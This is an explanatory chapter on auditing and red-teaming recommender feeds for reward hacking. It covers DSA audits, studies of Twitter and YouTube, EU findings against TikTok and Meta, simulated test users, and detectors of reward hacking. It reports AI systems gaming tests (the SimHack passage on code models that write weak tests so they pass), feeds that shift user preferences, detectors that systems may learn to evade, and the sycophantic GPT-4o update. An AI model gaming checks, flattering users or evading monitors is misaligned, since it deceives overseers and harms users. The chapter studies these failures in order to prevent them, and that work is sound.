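A company can also overfit to an audit without training on it. Suppose a bad version of the recommender has a 5% chance of passing a noisy audit. If engineers submit 20 such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Auditors can make overfitting harder by changing their samples and keeping some of their measures secret. They can't prevent it entirely, because an audit protects users only if its results influence the company. The safest response to a bad result is to find and fix the cause, then audit again with different measures.

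### Which kinds of access can show cause

Howard and colleagues divide evaluation methods into observation, self-report and experiments. Observation and self-report mostly describe what users see, while an experiment can show the effect of a design choice. Outsiders can run some experiments, so an auditor's type of access only partly determines what they can conclude.

| Access | Can it establish cause? | Main weakness |
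|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Yes, for how an account's behaviour changes its feed | Scripts may not behave like people |
| Donated browsing data | Only with a built-in comparison, such as random assignment | Volunteers are not typical users |
| User surveys | Only when they compare feeds under controlled conditions | People forget, and may not notice a harm |
| Platform data | Rarely, unless it includes the results of an experiment | The company decides what to record |
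| Internal experiments with long-run holdouts | Yes, including slow effects | Effects that reach both groups cancel out |

An auditor can set up many pairs of identical test accounts and have one account in each pair linger on dieting videos. Any consistent difference between the paired feeds is then an effect of the lingering. But a scripted account can keep watching long after most people would have scrolled past, so its feed may become one that few real users would see.

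Research on YouTube offers a warning for auditors. Studies found that people frequently reached extreme political channels through subscriptions and external links, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Before those studies, researchers had often suspected that YouTube's recommendations led people there.

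Donated data shows what real people saw, and surveys can measure things that no log records, such as whether someone was glad to have seen a post. Howard and colleagues describe one kind of survey, experience sampling, which prompts users at intervals to report what their feeds have just shown them. This relies less on memory than asking them about the past month does.

Platform data covers every user, which makes it the best source for finding rare harms, but it is weaker evidence of what causes them. If heavy users see more harmful posts, the feed may have made them heavy users, or they may just see more posts of every kind.

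The best evidence of slow effects comes from a long-run holdout, in which the company keeps a random group of users, perhaps 1%, on an older or simpler feed for months. Because the group is chosen at random, consistent differences between it and everyone else are effects of the newer system. A test that lasts a day or a week, like several of Kuaishou's, would miss a habit that takes months to form. An auditor could also survey both groups, which would measure something closer to true value than watch time does.

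Holdouts miss effects that reach both groups. If publishers write angrier posts because the new ranking rewards them, as one Polish party's staff said they did on Facebook, users in both groups see those posts. Milli and colleagues raise this limitation about an experiment by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram, which found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months.

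A holdout also depends on the company's cooperation. An auditor needs access to the unflattering results and some say in which outcomes the company measures.

### Twitter's ranking and a chronological feed

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter from outside in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users to install a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's personalised feed, and covered the screen meanwhile so that they couldn't read the tweets in advance. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

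Participants then answered questions about the tweets from both feeds, mixed together in random order. Both feeds came from the same person at the same moment, so the differences between them show the effect of Twitter's selection beyond the person's choice of accounts to follow.

The table gives the effect of Twitter's ranking relative to the chronological feed, measured in standard deviations of each answer in the chronological feed.

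| Outcome | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or other out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
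| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Milli and colleagues registered their outcomes and analysis in advance, and the significant results remained so after they corrected for testing 26 outcomes. Using GPT-4 to judge the tweets gave similar results.

Experiments inside Twitter had already found that the personalised feed increased time on the platform. If we take the chronological feed as the base policy and people's stated wishes as the measure of true value, the ranking as a whole was not reward hacking, because people wanted its tweets slightly more than those in the chronological feed. Its choice of political tweets looks much more like reward hacking, because people wanted those less. The overall average does not show this difference, just as the overall correlation did not show the problem in the invented feed.

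The researchers also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Stated preferences are therefore also an imperfect measure, at least for anyone who thinks a feed should expose people to opposing views.

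This result may partly reflect the small pool of tweets available to the third feed: only about 20 per person, around half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. In a variant, the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, which greatly reduced hostile content without increasing people's exposure to their own side.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They also had to consider each tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many of them. Twitter's recommendations had influenced whom people followed, so the chronological feed was not a completely independent baseline, which may have made the measured differences too small. The study also covered only a single moment in 2023, and X has since changed its ranker, so the figures are not estimates for today's feed.

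### YouTube's feedback buttons

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested whether YouTube's controls stopped unwanted recommendations. For *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) collected data on more than 560 million recommended videos from 22,722 volunteers, who donated it through a browser extension called RegretsReporter.

The study included a randomised controlled test of four controls, according to the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*. Random assignment matters because people who choose to press a button may differ from people who don't. An unwanted recommendation was one that resembled a video the person had already rejected. Engadget reported how many of these each control prevented:

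| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Even the most effective control left more than half of the unwanted recommendations in place. In a Mozilla survey of 2,757 participants, 39.3% felt the controls had no effect on their recommendations, according to DataEthics.

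YouTube rejected the criticism, saying the method did not account for how its controls work. The objection has some force, because someone who rejects one cookery video may still want others, and a test based on similarity would count those as failures. It is less convincing as a defence of the whole design, since a button that prevents only 11% of similar recommendations gives people little control over a topic they want to avoid.

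The test is now four years old, so it shouldn't be used to judge YouTube's current buttons. It remains a good model for an outside audit because Mozilla established cause without access to YouTube's internal systems. It also shows why an operator can't treat flags alone as protection, since De Toni and colleagues' cap on flagged items works only if the system acts on what people flag.

### How many views an audit needs

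Serious harms may make up a tiny share of views, so an audit can need a very large sample to notice a change. Platforms often report the violative view rate, which is the estimated percentage of views that go to content that breaks their rules. Suppose this rate rises from p₁ to p₂. The number of views that reviewers must check in each period is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

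The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real rise at 80%. For a rise from 0.05% to 0.10%, n is about 47,000. Reviewers would expect about 24 harmful views in the first sample and 47 in the second. With much smaller samples, chance could easily hide the doubling.

Meta reported that violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%. That rise would be harder to detect. An outside auditor would need about 195,000 views in each period to detect it, assuming a starting rate of 0.065%.

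These figures assume that reviewers make no mistakes and that each view comes from a different person. Relaxing either assumption makes a large difference:

| What the auditor is looking for | Views needed in each period |
|---|---|
| Overall rate doubles from 0.05% to 0.10% | 47,000 |
| The same, but reviewers wrongly flag one safe view in 1,000 | 110,000 |
| The same doubling, with 100 views per person and harm confined to a few people | 276,000 |
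| Rate doubles from 5% to 10% within a known high-risk group | 430 |

In the third row, all the harmful views go to 1% of users at first and 2% later, and 5% of each affected user's views are harmful. Views from the same person then tend to be alike, so 100 views from each of 470 people contain much less information than 47,000 views from different people. A sample of 470 people would include only about five affected users in the first period.

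An auditor could solve this by taking one view from each of 47,000 people, but then couldn't tell whether the harm was concentrated. If everyone watches the same amount, a 5% rate confined to 1% of users looks the same as a 0.05% rate for everybody. Someone who watches 200 videos a day would see ten harmful videos a day at the first rate and one every ten days at the second.

The last row shows that auditors need far fewer views when they know which group is affected. If the affected 1% are, for example, teenagers who search for diets, a few hundred of their views can reveal an effect that would barely show in tens of thousands of ordinary views. The auditor should define the group by something other than its past exposure to harm, because people selected for an unusually bad month will often have a better one next, regardless of any change to the feed.

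### Yearly audits and data access in the EU

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors check compliance with the Act's other duties, several of which concern recommenders. A platform must explain the main factors behind its recommendations, offer at least one version of its recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user, and assess and reduce the serious risks its systems create.

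The auditor's overall opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes. The platform then has a month to say how it will make them or explain why it won't.

Some of these duties are much easier to audit than others. An auditor can check in an afternoon whether a feed without profiling exists. Whether a platform has done enough about eating-disorder content is a matter of judgement, and the Act sets no passing violative view rate. An auditor may therefore end up assessing whether the company followed a careful process, which can still produce a bad feed.

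The company also chooses and pays its auditor, so a firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Article 37 bans fees that depend on the result, excludes firms that have recently sold the company related services, and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with the same platform. These rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the company can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

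Article 40 also lets researchers examine platforms without the company choosing or paying them. Vetted researchers can apply through a national regulator for internal data that would help them study serious risks in the EU. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Platforms must give a wider group of researchers access to data that is already public.

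Public data can show which posts exist and how many likes they have, but it usually can't show who saw them. Finding harm concentrated in 1% of users requires internal records of what each user saw. Even those records may not establish cause unless the company has already run a suitable experiment, because a right to data doesn't allow auditors to change users' feeds and run their own.

Access to public data has been a source of conflict. In October 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, issued preliminary findings against TikTok on the duty to provide it, according to ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*. X's €120 million fine under the Act was partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool outsiders used to follow posts in real time. The Commission's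 case over the lack of such a tool was still open at the end of November 2026, according to Punto Informatico's *DSA*.

### The Commission's findings on TikTok and Meta

The Commission can demand internal documents as well as data, which gives it better access than most auditors have. During 2026 it used these powers to examine how large feeds hold people's attention.

In February the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender among the features at fault. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*, the Commission judged TikTok's time-management tools ineffective because users could easily dismiss them. It thought the parental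 controls demanded too much time and skill from parents.

TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reported.

The Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Facebook and Instagram in July. Meta disputes the allegations and could face a fine of more than €12 billion, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*.

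The finding most relevant to reward hacking, from November 6, 2026, concerns the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's "For You" feed. The more a user watches or likes videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. The Commission's preliminary view is that this can harm mental health, and that TikTok did not adequately assess the risk or do enough to reduce it.

The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* summarises two failures in TikTok's safeguards. Measures to diversify the feed did not sufficiently reduce how often people saw similar videos. The "not interested" button might also fail to change the feed, because the algorithm gave more weight to viewing time than to explicit requests to see less of something. If so, TikTok had evidence of what people wanted but let viewing time, a proxy, override it.

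The Commission suggested that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would go further than the partial defences because it would change the proxy reward itself. An audit can give a regulator grounds to demand that change, but can't make it. Explicit preferences would need auditing too, since users can also misuse them, as the simulated groups that coordinated their flags showed.

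TikTok told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted its architecture, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. TikTok also said it gave users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. A randomised test like Mozilla's could largely settle the dispute over user control. TikTok could have one group of volunteers press "not interested" on a topic and another press a button that does nothing, then let an outside auditor compare their feeds over the following weeks.

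The Act had required yearly audits of both companies for some time before these findings. If the Commission is right, the auditors either missed the problems or reported them without getting them fixed. The findings are preliminary, and the companies may still persuade the Commission or a court to reject them.

Enforcement has been slow. In September 2026, 52 members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to act faster against Meta, after the company settled a similar case with most US states. A Commission spokesman replied that the American case had taken three years, while the EU had reached the same preliminary conclusions in two, according to Eunews (2026). He added that neither company had offered anything good enough to close the cases.

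At the end of November, the Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta on how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation decisions, but the case about addictive design continued. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports that by early December the Commission had issued 20 preliminary findings of breaches under the Act but had fined only three companies, X and the online marketplaces Temu and AliExpress. The Commission says that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services more than fines. TikTok, Facebook and Instagram can keep running the disputed designs until the Commission reaches a final decision or the companies agree to change them.

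## Adversarial testing before launch

Red-teaming looks for harm before launch, whereas audits of a running system find it after users have been exposed to it. Most written guidance on red-teaming concerns chatbots. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) describes the usual exercise in four steps. A company sets up a team with a goal, the team writes attack prompts and enters them into the model, reviewers identify which prompts produced harmful output, and the company acts on the findings.

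### A sequence instead of a reply

A feed's input is everything the user has watched, skipped and liked so far, and the user usually isn't asking for anything harmful. A tester therefore has to supply a history of behaviour instead of typing an attack. If a user either watches or skips each video, there are 1,024 possible histories after ten videos and about 10¹⁵ after fifty.

The output is also harder to judge. One video about dieting is harmless to most people, but forty in a row may harm a teenager who has begun skipping meals. Her reactions may also change as she watches, so a realistic test account would have to change too. Chatbots can also fail gradually over a long conversation, but testers learn much more from a single chatbot reply than from a single recommendation, which shows little beyond whether the harm filter worked.

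Nobody can search all those histories, so it matters which ones testers try. Most of the practitioners studied in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) treated their work as an open-ended search for as many failures as possible. The paper recommends narrower scenarios, built around a type of interaction, the needs of a particular community and the setting in which people will use the system. This advice, though written for language models, seems to suit recommenders even better.

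### Scripted accounts and rule-based users

The simplest test uses a scripted account. It might watch every video about dieting to the end, skip everything else and press "not interested" after an hour. The team runs the script against the old and new rankers, with the same catalogue, and compares how quickly dieting videos take over the feed and whether pressing the button reverses this. Outside auditors use similar accounts, but a company can test a ranker before releasing it and simulate a month of viewing overnight.

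A scripted test account shows what the feed recommends after a given sequence of actions, but not how many people would take those actions. It also behaves the same way whatever the feed recommends.

Some tests vary the user's condition. *First, do no harm* (2026) simulates people in a deepening mental-health crisis by raising a vulnerability score from 0 to 1. With a conventional recommender, about 10% of the top ten items were harmful at every score. With a ranker called RankAid, harmful items disappeared from the top ten as the score rose, and items rated as therapeutic increased from about 55% to nearly 95%. The result shows what a ranker could do when given the user's vulnerability score, but a platform would have to infer from behaviour that someone was in crisis.

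Rule-based users also change in response to what they see. The five simulated readers in Kasirzadeh and Evans's study of user tampering are an example, and toolkits such as RecSim let researchers build many more. These tests need few resources, are easy to repeat, and can expose a ranker that exploits a weakness in its users. But the tester has to think of the weakness first and write it into the rules.

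### Predicting how a policy would change preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes learning those rules from logs, so that operators can estimate how a new policy would change users' preferences before anyone uses it.

Preferences don't appear in logs, so the method starts by assuming how they produce choices. Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and an item as another list, x. The item's value to the user is the dot product uₜ·x, and when the system shows several items, the chance of choosing each one rises exponentially with its value.

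They then train a neural network on past sessions. The network takes what a user has seen and chosen so far as input and outputs a range of likely preferences for the next step. Training adjusts the network until applying the assumed choice rule to those preferences predicts what users chose.

To test a new policy, the operator runs the network forward:

1. The network estimates a user's current preferences from the log.
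2. The new policy recommends a set of items.
3. The choice rule picks one, and the operator adds it to the user's history as if it had happened.
4. The network estimates the user's preferences again, and the process repeats.

Many such runs, over many users, give a forecast of where the policy would take people.

The operator still has to decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a good change. They name some "safe" ones and treat a large departure from those as a reason to investigate. One crude reference is the user's starting preferences. The other is the preferences the user would have developed under a recommender that picked items at random, which they call natural shifts. The distance from a safe path is

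D = sum over t of the average of (xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ)

where xₜ is the item the user chose under the new policy. D is large when people choose things that suit the preferences the system has given them but would not have suited their safe preferences.

The same quantities can serve as a penalty. The policy then maximises the sum of the same items' values to users as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would naturally have become, instead of only the first of these.

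Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because they needed to know the true preferences to check the estimates. The users gradually adopted preferences that were easier to satisfy. The researchers deliberately made some preferences more predictable than others, so that a recommender could gain by pushing people towards them. They compared a myopic policy, which considers only the next choice, with one that used reinforcement learning (RL) to plan ahead. These are the average total values per session when training and evaluation both used the true users:

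| Policy | To users as they became | To users as they started | To users after natural shifts | Reported sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Unpenalised RL earned the most engagement by shifting users' preferences toward ones that were easy to satisfy. Its distance from the natural path was 7.49 + 1.09, or 8.58, and the penalty reduced this to 0.71. The penalised policy's high score in the last column is expected, because it was trained to raise that sum. The penalty also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few companies would agree.

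A platform would have only the learned network, not the true users. When the researchers used the network for both training and evaluation, the penalised policy still scored higher than the unpenalised one. But the network estimated the unpenalised policy's sum at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, and its value to users after natural shifts at +1.48 when the true value was −1.83. An operator could therefore use the forecasts to compare two policies, but a rule such as "launch if the value is above zero" would have approved the unpenalised policy.

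Carroll and colleagues did not test the method on real users, whose preferences depend on much more than a feed. They also acknowledge that natural shifts are a stand-in for something nobody can observe. A random feed reflects whatever people upload, so if a third of uploads were outrage, "natural" preferences would be shaped by a good deal of exposure to it. The penalty is conservative by design, so it can count against a feed that introduces someone to a hobby they come to love.

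### Language models as test users

Many recent simulators use a language model to play the user. The operator gives it a persona and a viewing history, shows it a page of recommendations and asks what it would click. This allows far more varied behaviour than a short list of rules, and researchers have worked hard to test whether it is realistic.

Evidence on whether language-model simulators can stand in for users before deployment is mixed. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) judge current simulators unreliable for this purpose in *PsyBer-Agent*. The simulators' individual actions are often plausible, but they have no explicit mechanism for boredom, fatigue or changing tastes, so small errors can accumulate over a session. *SR-Agent* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation that also found that simulators deviate systematically from human behaviour.

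Small errors in how a simulated person behaves matter most for the long runs of videos that a red-teamer cares about. Suppose a distressed person has a 60% chance of watching each further distressing video, and the simulated person has a 50% chance. The real person watches ten in a row about 0.6% of the time and the simulated one about 0.1% of the time, so the test underestimates how often this happens by a factor of about six.

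Personas can also have side effects. A tester who wants to know how a feed treats heavy users might describe some simulated users as very active. Simulators generally treat this trait as affecting only how long someone browses. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) reports that it also affects what the simulated user prefers. The tester would then be comparing simulated users with different tastes, and could blame the ranker for a difference that the persona introduced.

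*Mirroring Users* (2025) reports that simulators tuned on logged user feedback matched real preferences significantly better. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) reports that simulated users became more like people when given a realistic daily context, and includes a comparison with real A/B tests of food recommendations. Zhang and colleagues' own simulator gives each user three changing states, roughly mental energy, emotional satisfaction and how well the content fits the person's self-image. On the session lengths they tested, it behaved more like the users in real logs than simulators that relied on prompts alone did.

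These are improvements in predicting behaviour, which is easier than predicting harm. A simulator could forecast every click correctly without showing a tester which clicks people regretted. Zhang and colleagues describe their three states as constructs of the model, and nobody has checked them against independent measurements of how people feel. A simulator tuned on logs, like any method that learns from them, also has the least data on situations the old policy rarely created.

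Direct comparisons between simulated users and people remain scarce, according to *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), which compares them in conversations about tasks but not in feeds. Ma and Ren (2026), in *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems*, distinguish two kinds of check. A reviewer can read a simulated session and notice a choice that contradicts the persona, which is useful for fixing the simulator. Showing that simulated users behave like a population of real ones requires a statistical comparison.

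Simulated users in red-teaming don't have to be typical. If a simulated teenager ends up with a feed full of self-harm videos, engineers can inspect the sequence of interactions and decide whether a real teenager could have produced it. The simulator's realism matters much more when no harmful feeds appear, because engineers then have no such sequence to inspect.

### Hostile uploaders and fake profiles

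Other failures begin when people try to manipulate the feed. They may upload posts designed to pass the harm filter, or run fake accounts whose clicks and ratings make an item look popular. The groups that misused "Not interested" in De Toni and colleagues' simulation did something similar. Fake accounts are becoming more convincing. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* that even advanced detectors had difficulty spotting fake profiles run by language-model agents.

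Researchers have often tested such attacks by training a recommender on data that includes the fake profiles and checking whether the promoted item rose in the rankings. This doesn't show whether the item would rise only in the fake accounts' own feeds or also reach a few real users, whose clicks would give it genuine support in the next round of training.

*CoSimRec* (2026) measures this second stage. It simulates ordinary users alongside coordinated accounts, feeds everyone's responses back into the recommender and records how often the promoted content reaches and engages the ordinary users. The rules for how users respond and the sequence of random numbers stay fixed while the coordination changes, so any difference in exposure comes from the coordination and the feedback it sets off. The result depends on how realistic the simulated ordinary users are.

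### Testing the reward itself

Engineers can test a reward without simulating a user. The easiest way is to list the items with the highest predicted rewards and have people look at them. In the invented feed, every item at the top of that list would be harmful. Engineers can also test more systematically by altering an item in a way that shouldn't change its value, such as by giving the same video a more alarming title, and checking whether the predicted reward changes.

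Another approach is to detect when the proxy and the true objective diverge during training. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built six automatic detectors for this and related failures, and a later version of the paper frames the work as evaluator stress tests. The detector most relevant to recommenders tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward over 50 steps at a time and raises an alarm when it drops more than 0.5 below its expected level.

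This would work well in the invented feed, where the correlation starts at 0.29. Under the KL-penalised policy with β = 2, the correlation is about −0.09, which does not trigger the alarm, and true value is still slightly above the base policy's. With β = 1, it is about −0.46, which triggers the alarm, and true value has fallen below the base policy's. However, calculating the correlation requires the true reward. Researchers can supply one in a game or simulator, but a platform would need surveys or something similar.

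Across 2,156 expert-labelled training episodes, the six detectors together caught 81.7% of the hacking, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. About 21% of those episodes involved hacking. In a system where only 1% of episodes involved hacking, detectors with the same error rates would be correct in about 12% of their alarms, and engineers might start to ignore the alarms.

The study's recommender is simulated, with clicks as the proxy and satisfaction as the true objective. The gap between the two reached 34%. Across the recommender and two other simulated applications, hacking occurred in 11.6–18.7% of episodes without countermeasures and 2.9–4.2% with them. Shihab and colleagues don't explain why this reduction is larger than the 54.6% they report elsewhere for their combined countermeasures. They warn that simulation may make their results look better than they should, and they expect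 worse trade-offs in production, where objectives conflict and systems may learn to evade the detectors.

### Predicting when hacking will start

Engineers would save a lot of trouble if they could tell in advance which training plans will lead to reward hacking. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tries to predict this for language models that learn to write code by reinforcement learning, but does not test the method on recommenders.

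In their experiments, a model could earn full reward by solving a programming problem or by cheating, for example by writing its own weak tests and passing them. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which the model cheats in at least half of its attempts.

SimHack predicts the onset of cheating by tracking three probabilities for each problem instead of modelling the network's billions of parameters. These are the probabilities that the model will answer correctly, cheat or do something else. At each simulated step, SimHack draws some attempts from these probabilities, then updates them for every problem according to which attempts earned reward. Because each update covers every problem, successful cheating on one can raise the chance of cheating on others, as happens in real training. SimHack learns the update rule from a few real training runs.

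Deng and colleagues fitted the SimHack simulator to ten runs of a small model, then used it to predict when hacking would begin under eight training plans for a model nearly seven times as large. The median predicted onset was off by 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Estimates from five real runs of each plan were less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because onset varies a lot from run to run. The team also used SimHack to choose the order of the problems. In real training, these orders delayed hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard ones.

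Two of the findings are relevant to recommenders, if they carry over. How often a model cheated before training did not determine how soon cheating took over, so a test that finds no cheating in the starting policy may be poor evidence about the policy that training will produce. Hacking also started earlier when the model made more attempts at each problem, because rare cheats were then more likely to turn up and earn reward. Recommenders that train on larger groups of candidates might also start hacking earlier.

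An equivalent simulator for a feed would be hard to build. The simulator needs several complete training runs on the same set of problems, along with labels showing which attempts were cheating. Deng and colleagues could check the code against hidden tests, but a recommender team has no such test for whether a video was worth watching. The team would have to label recommendations by some trusted measure before it could predict anything.

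### Who looks, and what they are told to find

The people who plan a test decide which users to simulate and which harms to count. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) compares AI red-teaming with the early days of content moderation, when social media companies relied on their own employees to spot harmful posts. Those companies often underestimated the harms faced by women, by marginalised racial and ethnic groups and by people with stigmatised sexual or gender identities. Outside experts help, but their backgrounds also influence what they test. OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before it released GPT-4, and most had backgrounds in cybersecurity or in trust and safety, the field that handles abuse on platforms.

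Even the wording of the instructions has an effect. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than five hundred words, with or without examples and definitions of harm. They then took five real sets of instructions and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. A language model followed each version to attack five models, including a copy of itself, for 22,500 attacks in all. This is how often the attacks produced a harmful answer, according to an automated judge:

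| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Changing the harm that attackers were asked to pursue typically shifted their odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as changing the model under attack, which shifted them by 1.31. A report that a system resisted 85% of attacks therefore means little unless readers know what the attackers were asked to do.

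The results on examples and definitions are weaker than they look, because these features came with the five original sets of instructions and some other difference between those sets may explain the effect. The instruction features that Feffer and colleagues measured also account for only about 6% of the variation in their statistical model. All the attackers were language models, and people might be less sensitive to wording or sensitive to different things.

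The study did not test recommenders, but the choice of which harm to look for is likely to matter at least as much for them. A team told to look for eating-disorder content will script accounts that watch dieting videos, but probably not the account of a lonely man whose feed slowly fills with gambling tips.

### What a clean result allows

Suppose a team runs 10,000 sessions chosen at random and finds no failures. If each session has a probability p of failing, the chance of seeing none in n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time solves

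(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If 10,000 test sessions produce no failures, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.03%. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but on a platform with 100 million sessions a day, a rate of 0.03% would mean 30,000 failed sessions a day. To lower that limit to one failed session a day, the team would need about 300 million test sessions without a failure.

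A better choice of sessions achieves more than a larger number of them:

| Clean test | Highest failure rate it allows | Failed sessions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random sessions | 0.03% of all sessions | 30,000 |
| 1 million random sessions | 0.0003% of all sessions | 300 |
| 10,000 sessions, all from a vulnerable 1% of users | 0.03% of that group's sessions | 300 in that group |

The last row assumes that the group accounts for 1 million of the day's sessions. A random test of 10,000 sessions would include only about 100 from the group, and even if none of those failed, the group's failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Drawing all 10,000 from the group would lower that limit a hundredfold, provided the team has picked the right group, but it wouldn't measure the failure rate for anyone else.

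The formula also assumes that the sessions are independent. If the team has 100 scripts and runs each 100 times with nearly identical results, the evidence is worth closer to 100 sessions than 10,000, and the limit rises to about 3%, or 3 million sessions a day. If reviewers notice only half of the failures, the limit doubles. Sessions of 20 videos can't reveal a problem that starts at the fiftieth video, however many sessions the team runs.

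When the users are simulated, the limit applies to the simulated population, and how far it applies to real people depends on how realistic the simulation is. Ofcom says of red-teaming in general that controlled tests do not always mirror how people use a system after release. The formula doesn't apply to sessions that a red-teamer has chosen because they look likely to fail. Those sessions are the best way to find a failure, but they can't be used to estimate how common failures are.

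As with audits, a team that has patched the system to pass one set of sessions needs fresh ones for the next test.

### TikTok Lite

EU law requires the largest platforms to assess their risks before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The first serious test of this duty came in April 2024, after TikTok released the TikTok Lite app in France and Spain. The app included a programme that gave users points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers.

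The programme paid people to increase their watch time, which a recommender uses as a proxy for how much they value a video. Watch time is weaker evidence of value when the viewer is also earning a voucher, so any correlation between watch time and true value that TikTok had measured beforehand might no longer have held.

The European Commission opened proceedings on April 22, 2024. It suspected that TikTok had launched the programme without first assessing its risks, particularly addiction, and was especially concerned about children. It also said it intended to suspend the programme across the EU. TikTok replied that the rewards were not available to anyone under 18 and that it limited how much viewing could earn points each day. On April 24, TikTok voluntarily suspended the programme. It later committed to withdraw it from the EU permanently, and the Commission made that commitment binding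 in August.

The case took 105 days, much less than the Commission's cases over addictive design. One likely reason is that checking whether a risk assessment exists is far easier than proving that a feed is addictive. The programme was also new, and TikTok could drop it without changing its main product. The Commission never established that the programme had harmed anyone. The case also doesn't show whether an assessment would have been any good, since a company can meet the duty to assess with a document that finds little risk.

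### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI tested its late April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, before releasing it. But users quickly noticed that the chatbot had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing too readily even when they described bad decisions or delusions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after the rollout finished.

In its May 2 post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained what it thought had gone wrong. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

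Before launch, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard offline evaluations, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluation and A/B test results and released it.

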